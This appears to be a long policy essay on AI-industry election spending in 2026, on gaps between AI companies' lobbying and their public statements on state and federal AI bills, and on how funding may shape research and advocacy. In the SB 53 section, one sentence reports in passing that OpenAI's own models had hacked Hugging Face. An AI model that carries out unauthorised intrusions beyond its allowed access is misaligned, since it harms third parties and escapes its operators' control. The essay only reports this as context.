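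Carson said Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". The defeat is weak evidence for that, because Republicans lost in many places where they had seemed safe. An unpopular war in Iran and high living costs helped Democrats win eight Senate seats from them. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so their views on AI probably mattered less than their party.

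Public First's best-known successes were Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, two state legislators who had written AI laws and will now sit in the House. Rutinel made his work on AI central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Both men were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats, so they might have won without the money. Either way, they will bring more knowledge of AI law to the House than most new members.

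Supporters of regulation may have made their clearest gains in contests between Democrats. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First super PAC. In California, Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Voters in these races couldn't choose by party, so advertising could influence them more.

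### Why a high win rate shows so little

Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 43 wins out of 48, slightly more than Leading the Future got.

The network put much of its money on likely winners. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, which combined federal spending records with independent race ratings, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and about $8.5 million on the general election, so 5% is roughly $3 million.

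Most of the general election money came from Leading the Future. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), it had spent $7.4 million by 26 October, 31% of it in competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million. The final share for competitive races was probably nearer 8%, because the South Carolina race eventually drew $4.8 million.

The share may be low because the networks retreated. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told the Intercept that AI companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Candidates in close races might not have wanted the industry's help.

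Leading the Future had also preferred primaries from the start, because it thought its money would do more there to make candidates better known and influence their approach to AI policy. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary is often the only real contest, so The Intercept's 5% doesn't mean that the other 95% was wasted. Most of the primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, although the 12th district accounts for 42% of it.

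Even in primaries, the network often chose strong candidates. Kevin Hern was already the frontrunner in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary when the network announced its support, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Other candidates had more to gain, such as Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, who faced a crowded Republican field. The network ran a six-figure advertising campaign for her, which may have helped her win the nomination in March, but she lost in November, so the network gained no vote in Congress.

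### What research says about campaign spending

Political scientists have tried to measure what campaigns change, rather than how often their candidates win. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 paper, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. In these experiments, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by mail, phone or at the door and leaves the others alone. Researchers then compare how the two groups say they will vote. In general elections, contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose.

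Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. That supports Leading the Future's decision to spend early and makes an effect in the 12th district more plausible than one in South Carolina. But few of the experiments tested television ads, which both AI networks bought heavily.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) studied races from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of advertisements. They found that advertising persuades people, and much more so in elections for lower offices than for president. The effect depends on a candidate's advertising advantage over the opponent, so heavy spending by both sides can mostly cancel out.

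Steven Levitt (1994) reduced the problem of donors choosing likely winners by studying House elections between 1972 and 1990 in which the same two candidates met more than once. Their personal appeal stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. An extra $100,000 in spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate no more than about a third of a percentage point.

This research gives a reason to doubt large claims by either network, though none of it covers a primary in which a new industry spends millions against one candidate and makes him better known. In the 12th district, a swing of just over two points from Lasher to Bores would have changed the winner. An advertising campaign could plausibly have had an effect that large, but so could Nadler's endorsement.

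### Did the money frighten legislators?

A super PAC can succeed without winning many races if legislators change their behaviour to avoid becoming its next target. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers "into not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

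The cryptocurrency industry's experience suggests that this can work. After Fairshake's spending in the 2024 elections, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of ordinary currencies. But Fairshake also helped elect many allies, and President Trump wanted the law, so its passage doesn't show how many members voted out of fear.

For AI, the evidence that the money deters legislators comes mostly from the network's critics, such as Bores and Doug Calidas, who say politicians are scared. A legislator who drops an AI bill to avoid a $5 million advertising campaign is unlikely to say so, while those who defy the industry want publicity. Public examples therefore overrepresent defiance.

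Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had helped defeat, won a state Senate seat after attacking AI super PACs in his campaign, and he plans to keep working on AI policy, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). His case shows that a Republican can defy both the White House and AI super PACs and win, though it is better evidence about White House pressure than about super PAC spending.

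Some politicians the network backed also support AI rules. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who has since been elected governor of Florida and supports state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, wants federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". They evidently didn't think that accepting the money, or the risk of losing it next time, required them to oppose regulation.

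A better test would compare legislators who planned to run for Congress with colleagues who did not, before and after the network named Bores as a target. If only the first group began sponsoring fewer AI bills, that would be good evidence of deterrence. Without such a comparison, I think the threat probably had some effect early in 2026 and less by November. The network never attacked a second congressional candidate, and the election gave members a stronger reason to worry about voters. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending.

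Some people on the industry's side also seem disappointed. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it that month and said he would not give again. The network still had just over $20 million after the election and intends to spend in 2028.

The network's money may be more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will hold fewer than 60 seats, so to pass a strict federal law they would need some Republican votes and then Trump's signature. A few senators who are grateful for the network's support or nervous about its opposition could therefore be enough to block one. But the national law that the network wants would also need 60 votes.

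## Do AI companies lobby for the rules they endorse in public?

Election money helps choose the people who write AI laws. AI companies also try to change the laws directly, through testimony, letters and paid lobbyists, and enough of this is on record to compare with what they tell the public. In some cases, a company is on record both endorsing a rule and trying to avoid a similar one. In other cases, the inconsistency is inferred from a guess about the company's lobbying or the motive behind it.

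### Altman's licence and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. His prepared remarks, as quoted by AIwire (2023), were more tentative and said the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of such models. Later that month, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, called for licences for the most capable models.

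Five weeks after the hearing, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents about OpenAI's contacts with European officials. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency and human oversight. In September 2022 OpenAI had sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself. The company objected to an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions.

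OpenAI got most of this in the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar approach, in which the strictest duties fall on whoever puts AI to a risky use. For example, if a bank used GPT-3 to screen job applicants, the bank would carry most of the burden, not OpenAI.

OpenAI told Perrigo that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the company asks politicians to regulate it and boasts about its safety measures, but refuses when someone proposes making those measures a legal minimum.

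Leufer's criticism of the paper is fair, since OpenAI offered its own safeguards as a reason to escape the stricter class. But every document Perrigo describes dates from before Altman's testimony; the latest records a meeting in March 2023. After the hearing, Altman complained in public. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat. A company can also consistently want licences for future systems without thinking that GPT-3 was dangerous. The documents show that OpenAI sought lighter duties for products it was already selling, but the claim that its call for licensing was insincere is an inference.

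Altman's later change of position is easier to establish. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 he asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". In June 2026 he went to Washington to oppose any requirement that developers get government approval before releasing a model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). A licence to release a model is a form of government approval, so he was openly arguing against something close to what he had proposed three years earlier. He also asked Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for AI testing.

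### What the companies wanted from SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious American attempt to impose binding rules on frontier AI developers. It would have required any company that spent more than $100 million training a model to test whether the model could help cause mass casualties or major cyberattacks, and to write a plan for managing those dangers, called a safety and security protocol.

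OpenAI opposed it, arguing in a letter to Wiener that weapons and national security are federal matters and that states should limit themselves to subjects such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and data centres (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI said it supported three bills in Congress. One would give legal backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third was about education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to test anything.

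The gap between OpenAI's public position and its lobbying is documented but limited. Its preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's earlier request for a federal agency. But OpenAI opposed the binding rule that had been proposed and did not name a binding federal bill it wanted instead.

Google and Meta also wrote against the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google warned that it would make California one of the "world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta feared that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if the law held them responsible for what other people did with the code. The Markup lists Microsoft among the companies that sent lawmakers long letters, but doesn't quote its objections. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight trade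 associations and policy groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, complaining that some of its mandates went beyond the EU's.

By then, all the big AI labs had promised governments that they would test their models. They could argue that a promise is easier to adapt than a law as testing methods improve. Wiener answered that nobody knows who will run these companies in five years, or what pressure they will face to make a profit.

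Anthropic, by contrast, told a legislative committee in July 2024 that it did not support the bill as written and would commit to supporting it only if legislators made all the changes it requested (Anthropic, 2024). A month later, legislators had made some of those changes.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to another agency |
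| Limit enforcement before any harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Narrowed it, but kept more than Anthropic wanted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Left the deadline too short for Anthropic |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Left it too broad for Anthropic |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them |

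Most of these requests would have weakened the bill. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so the state would probably prescribe some bad ones. When Anthropic first applied its own safety policy to a product, the policy turned out to be ambiguous in many places. It proposed letting each company write its own protocol and making the company share liability if a poor one led to a catastrophe. Liability would give developers a strong incentive to write good protocols, but a court could impose it only after a catastrophe, when the damage might exceed what the company could pay. Some of the other requests, such as removing contractors from the whistleblower rules, had little to do with scientific uncertainty.

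After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. The letter fell short of an endorsement, but it was useful to the bill's supporters because a company the bill would cover had told the governor that it could manage the burden. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments had taken Anthropic's concerns into account. Elon Musk publicly backed the bill.

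Anthropic bargained openly over the bill and moved towards support when it got part of what it wanted, so its lobbying matched its public statements. The legislature weakened the bill to meet objections like Anthropic's, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, Fortune (2024) reported.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's change of mind

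Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less. His office described it as writing into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. That may be why it passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared several state bills and found that the strictest failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill. The law's 15-day reporting deadline is the one Anthropic had requested in 2024. In its endorsement, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. But its earlier letter to Newsom had called the protocols in the amended SB 1047 flexible and their details "up to" the companies. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53 because it already published a safety framework, but the law prevents it from dropping the framework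 later.

In August 2025, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat frontier developers as meeting California's requirements if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He did not mention SB 53 by name. Under his proposal, a company could have met the state's requirements by signing a voluntary testing agreement with a federal agency, even if the agreement didn't cover everything in the state's law. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI had also lobbied the European Commission to soften the EU code that it now offered as a substitute.

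Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law contains a much narrower version of the idea, which lets California accept a suitable federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed.

A year later OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, and better security throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its own models had hacked Hugging Face a month earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" against newer competitors but might be necessary anyway.

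In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) backed four more California bills. They covered independent assessment of AI risks, standards for AI auditors, chatbots for children and screening of synthetic DNA orders. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could help prevent a veto but came too late to help them through committee. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its view.

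Lehane was less open about the earlier laws. He wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025, and his letter asked for a way around the state's requirements. OpenAI may mean that it supports the law now, but the wording would mislead a reader who did not know this history. This is one of the best-documented differences between an AI company's public statements and its lobbying.

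### The subpoenas

While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to nonprofits that had criticised it. It issued them as part of Musk's lawsuit over its move away from its nonprofit structure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy brought one to his home in August 2025. In it, OpenAI asked for messages about SB 53 and information about Musk's role in funding Encode. NBC News found at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, including the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

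Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. He said that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind the groups opposing its restructuring, and that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode replied that Musk does not fund it.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money. It is less convincing for the demand for messages about SB 53, which was not at issue in the lawsuit, although OpenAI could argue that the messages might have revealed coordination with Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer over the subpoenas. The demands and their timing are documented, but Calvin's view that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a small group has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena whatever the sender intended.

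### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic had not taken a formal position. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies. The AI Alliance, an industry and academic group founded by Meta and IBM, ran ads against the bill.

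Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the version she agreed to sign in December. Lehane now lists the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported, but that support is for the softened version.

OpenAI's support for Illinois' SB 315 is stronger evidence of a change. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, that law was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors. OpenAI also supports independent audits in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature.

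### Preemption

Nearly every AI company says it would prefer one national law. They disagree about what should happen to state laws until Congress passes one.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state rules in return for their voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked for federal law to override state law on frontier AI. That June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate later rejected. Dario Amodei had argued against the moratorium in the New York Times because he wanted a federal transparency standard first.

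Anthropic held to that position in June 2026, when it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). OpenAI had moved closer to that position by September, when Lehane wrote that states should keep acting until Congress does, and that their laws could become a national baseline for Congress to adopt later. PYMNTS had dated the start of this shift to summer 2025, after the moratorium failed. OpenAI may have turned to the states because its preferred approach was no longer available, but the order of events can't prove it.

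| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Ten-year moratorium (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought another way to comply; now says it has supported the law | Welcomed the softened version | Had asked for relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Withheld support, then leaned in favour after amendments | Endorsed | Criticised the first version, welcomed the softened one | Opposed |
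| Google | Opposed | No clear position found | No clear position found | Reported to have lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it passed | Co-founded a group that advertised against it | Reported to have lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | Listed among the opponents | No clear position found | No clear position found | Reported to have lobbied for it |

Of the five companies, Meta has the record least friendly to regulation, but that record contains few contradictions. Meta rarely asked for strict rules, and in July 2025 it openly refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which the other four accepted. Microsoft's record is less consistent, because it called for licences in 2023 and, if the Financial Times is right, lobbied two years later for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal licence to replace them.

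Musk's record is mixed too. He backed SB 1047, but xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Colorado replaced that law before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and the privacy group EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The 2024 law was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so opposing it does not contradict Musk's warnings about catastrophe.

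Company support for the bills of 2026 is harder to interpret because they combine preemption with real duties. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act paired its three-year freeze on state laws with outside audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company could have supported that draft for the freeze, the audits or both.

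In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, Public Citizen wrote that "Big Tech is celebrating" the draft. That is a guess about the companies' views unless a company said so. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Act itself in July, Trahan's office collected praise from researchers and advocacy groups in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, but quoted no AI company. This doesn't show that the companies opposed the bill.

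OpenAI's statement in September leaves a similar doubt. Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned and wrote that OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially" raise the safety bar. The same day, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge action, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. But Lehane did not name a federal bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that month that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. If he is right, OpenAI could have endorsed specific text without much harm to its relations with the rest of the industry.

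### A ballot measure on children and AI

OpenAI has also pledged money to support a rule. In late 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots for minors, and OpenAI filed a competing one. In January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI promised $10 million for the campaign.

California's legislature generally can't change a law that voters have approved unless the law allows it or voters agree, so a company that helps write a ballot measure can limit later amendments. OpenAI's promise not to fund super PACs or 501(c)(4)s doesn't rule out funding a ballot-measure campaign, because a ballot-measure committee doesn't have to be either.

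By August OpenAI was supporting legislation on the same subject. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in favour of SB 1119, which requires companion chatbots to have parental controls, age checks and independent audits. These are real duties for the maker of ChatGPT, but they protect children from harmful conversations and would do little about the catastrophic risks that Altman had wanted licences to address.

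### What lobbying totals leave out

Meta reported spending a total of about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Google's parent company and Microsoft reported totals between those amounts. Full totals for 2026 do not exist yet, because reports on the last three months of the year are due on 20 January 2027.

Meta's total was almost nine times OpenAI's, but the difference doesn't measure opposition to AI rules, because Meta's lobbyists also work on privacy, competition, taxes and children's use of social media. The reports also don't show that Anthropic and Meta took opposite sides on the moratorium. The totals aren't fully comparable, because a company may use either the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state and grassroots work, or the narrower federal one.

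Trade associations that represent AI companies also lobby on AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, after opposing it at a hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast. The governor signed it anyway. Outsiders can only infer which members wanted the association to request the veto.

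Much of the industry's influence may not appear in lobbying reports. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on. Thirteen described advocacy, which includes lobbying. Nine mentioned control over information, which matters because companies know far more about their models than legislators do. Seven pointed to the industry's prestige and seven to its influence on the media.

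The experts worried most that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favour some goals over others. Their answers show what informed people had noticed, not how often companies used each method or whether it worked. With only 17 interviews, the difference between 15 and 13 means little. Ten experts also described what Wei and colleagues call academic capture, in which industry money and access influence what researchers study and conclude.

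## Does the money change what recipients say?

The experts who described academic capture to Wei and colleagues were talking about companies and universities, but the same worry applies to any group that takes AI money, including nonprofits that test AI models or campaign for AI laws. A donor can influence what these groups contribute to public debate in four ways, some of which don't require anyone to change their mind.

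Suppose the founder of an AI company dislikes compulsory audits and has $1 million a year to give to think tanks. The founder could pay one that already opposes audits to hire more staff, so that legislators hear its view more often, though nobody there has changed their mind. The founder could instead offer grants for research on AI and jobs, so that a think tank with no view on audits never studies them. A think tank that favours audits might keep quiet about them while its grant is up for renewal, even if the founder has never raised the subject. A legislator who distrusts the company may also believe its argument when one of these think tanks makes it.

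Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. If a funder's grantees share its views, for example, it may have chosen them because they already agreed.

### Evidence from other industries

Some large companies use charity for political ends. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied the foundations of large American corporations in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020). In a 2019 draft, Bertrand and colleagues report that when a representative joins a congressional committee that matters to a company, the company's foundation gives more to charities in that representative's district. The charities are unlikely to have become needier at that moment, so the timing suggests a political motive. The economists estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what corporate political action committees give in a year.

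*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to US federal agencies about proposed regulations between 2003 and 2016. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same regulation as a company if the company's foundation had given it money the year before. The study compares the same company and nonprofit at different times, so this result doesn't simply reflect pairs that always care about the same issues. The wording of their comments was also more alike after a gift. When an agency explained its final rule, its language was closer to a company's comments if one of the company's recent grantees had also commented.

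The 76% is an increase from a low starting point, not the share of grantees that echo their donors. On average, about 10% of a company's comments were on regulations that a recent grantee had also commented on.

The economists offer two explanations. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, or companies may be giving money to nonprofits that already agree with them just when a relevant regulation comes up. The second explanation requires very precise timing, since comments from the same company and nonprofit became more alike after a gift, but the economists can't rule it out with their data. Either way, an agency that doesn't know about the gift will treat the nonprofit's comment as independent support. Monsanto seems to have understood this. In a leaked email about outside experts who would defend the company's weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto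 in the background".

Individual cases point both ways. After Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association went from calling soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay to calling the evidence unclear. But when utility companies gave money to local chapters of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and asked for their help with rules favourable to fossil fuels, the national office published a paper denouncing the practice.

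Medical research allows a more direct comparison, because many studies have no company sponsor. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers about drug and medical device studies, found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies also had favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, though Cochrane rated the evidence for that figure as low quality.

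Sound methods don't rule out a sponsor's influence. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who received the treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor can also influence a well-run study by choosing what to test, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

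In AI, the medical evidence is most relevant to a developer that pays for tests of its own model. It is less relevant to a foundation that pays a think tank to write about AI laws, because the foundation isn't selling the product under study.

### Who pays for AI research?

Most research on AI funding counts how many people have taken company money, without testing whether it changed their work. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They found enough funding information for 149, and 77 of those (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. The true share for all 267 could be from 29%, if none of the other 118 had taken such money, to 73%, if all had. When the researchers also counted past jobs and support during graduate school, the share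 among professors with known funding rose to 84%.

Abdalla and Abdalla worried most about professors who had published on AI ethics, since governments ask them for advice. Of the 33 with known funding, 19 (58%) had received company money. Among professors who worked on AI of any kind, the share was also 58% (48 of 83). The companies therefore don't seem to have singled out ethicists at these universities.

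Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which funded scientists to create doubt about the dangers of smoking. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents for technology companies and say they can't prove that these companies are trying to influence academics. They also didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

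Other counts give lower figures because they use narrower definitions. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Going by the papers' acknowledgements, companies funded about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022, while public and nonprofit funders supported 51%. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three papers on language technology, but did not treat that as a problem in itself.

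Gnewuch and Ruas also found that 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2% of those with no listed funder. The funding may bring papers more attention, or companies may be funding the best researchers, but in both cases the subjects companies prefer get more attention.

The best evidence on whether companies steer what researchers study comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. About half had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. These ties were especially common in papers about people sharing misinformation and rare in papers about how the platforms themselves work. That pattern would suit a company that wanted to blame users instead of its product, but the study can't show that company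 money caused it. Scientists who already studied users may have been more willing to work with the companies.

AI policy has a similar risk. The think tanks that received OpenAI's policy grants in August include the American Enterprise Institute on the right and the Progressive Policy Institute on the left (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). OpenAI chose the subject, AI's economic and social effects and how to deal with them, though it can't have chosen all the recipients for shared politics. One of these small grants is unlikely to change a large think tank's position on AI laws, but it can determine what one of its researchers works on for six months.

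Undisclosed ties can also lend a company credibility. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a prominent AI policy proposal did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A legislator who knew this might have read the proposal differently, even if every author sincerely believed in it.

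Futurism makes a stronger accusation, that OpenAI used a child-safety coalition as a "front group" to win favour with regulators. The claim about OpenAI's motive is an inference. OpenAI had publicly promised to fund a ballot measure on children and AI, so its interest in the subject was known.

### PauseAI US and Coefficient Giving

The most specific accusation against a safety funder comes from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She believes the real reason was that it serves Anthropic's interests.

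The circumstances make her suspicion understandable. In 2023 Moskovitz and Tuna had not yet moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, and Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. A shortage of money also probably doesn't explain the continuing lack of support, since PauseAI US's budget of about $440,000 a year is roughly 0.1% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

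But Elmore's post contains no document or statement from the funder that shows this motive. One reader replied that people who care about AI risk simply disagree about whether a pause movement would work, how much safety research can be done inside AI companies and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore answered that people in effective altruism, the movement Coefficient grew out of, reject a pause mostly because they fear losing their reputation with the industry and their access to it. If she is right, a funder could favour Anthropic unintentionally by avoiding any group that might embarrass its other grantees.

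PauseAI US has had trouble with other funders too. *PauseAI US needs money* (Elmore, 2024) reported that the group had received several early grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund but nothing in that year's main round. The fund's main donor, Tallinn, has long supported groups that want to halt AI development. The title of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* indicates that the international PauseAI organisation has cut its ties with the American group, which may now give funders another reason for caution.

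The best evidence against Elmore's explanation is the grant that Moskovitz is due to make to PauseAI Global through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He would be unlikely to approve it if his priority were to protect Anthropic. But the grant doesn't settle what happened in 2023, and the fund's evaluators, not Coefficient's staff, recommended it.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered the general charge of favouring Anthropic by telling Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient doesn't have "the same personal stakes" in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others do. But Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of the new AI money. Coefficient therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff even if its own founders never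 profit from their shares.

Like every funder, Coefficient decides which groups get its money, but its reasons for turning down PauseAI US remain unproven. Its grants database doesn't show how much it gives to groups that campaign for laws Anthropic opposes. Publishing that figure could make the charge easier to test.

### Grantees that criticise their funders

Some recipients publish things their funders might dislike. Transformer, a Coefficient grantee, was the first to report the limits on Anthropic's gift to Public First Action. It also criticised the group for hiding its donors, although the group campaigns for the kind of AI safety rules that many Coefficient grantees want. Transformer also reported Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and included a note about its own funders.

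These articles show that Coefficient's money doesn't prevent all criticism, but there's no way to tell how often it does, because nobody can count the articles that editors decided not to commission.

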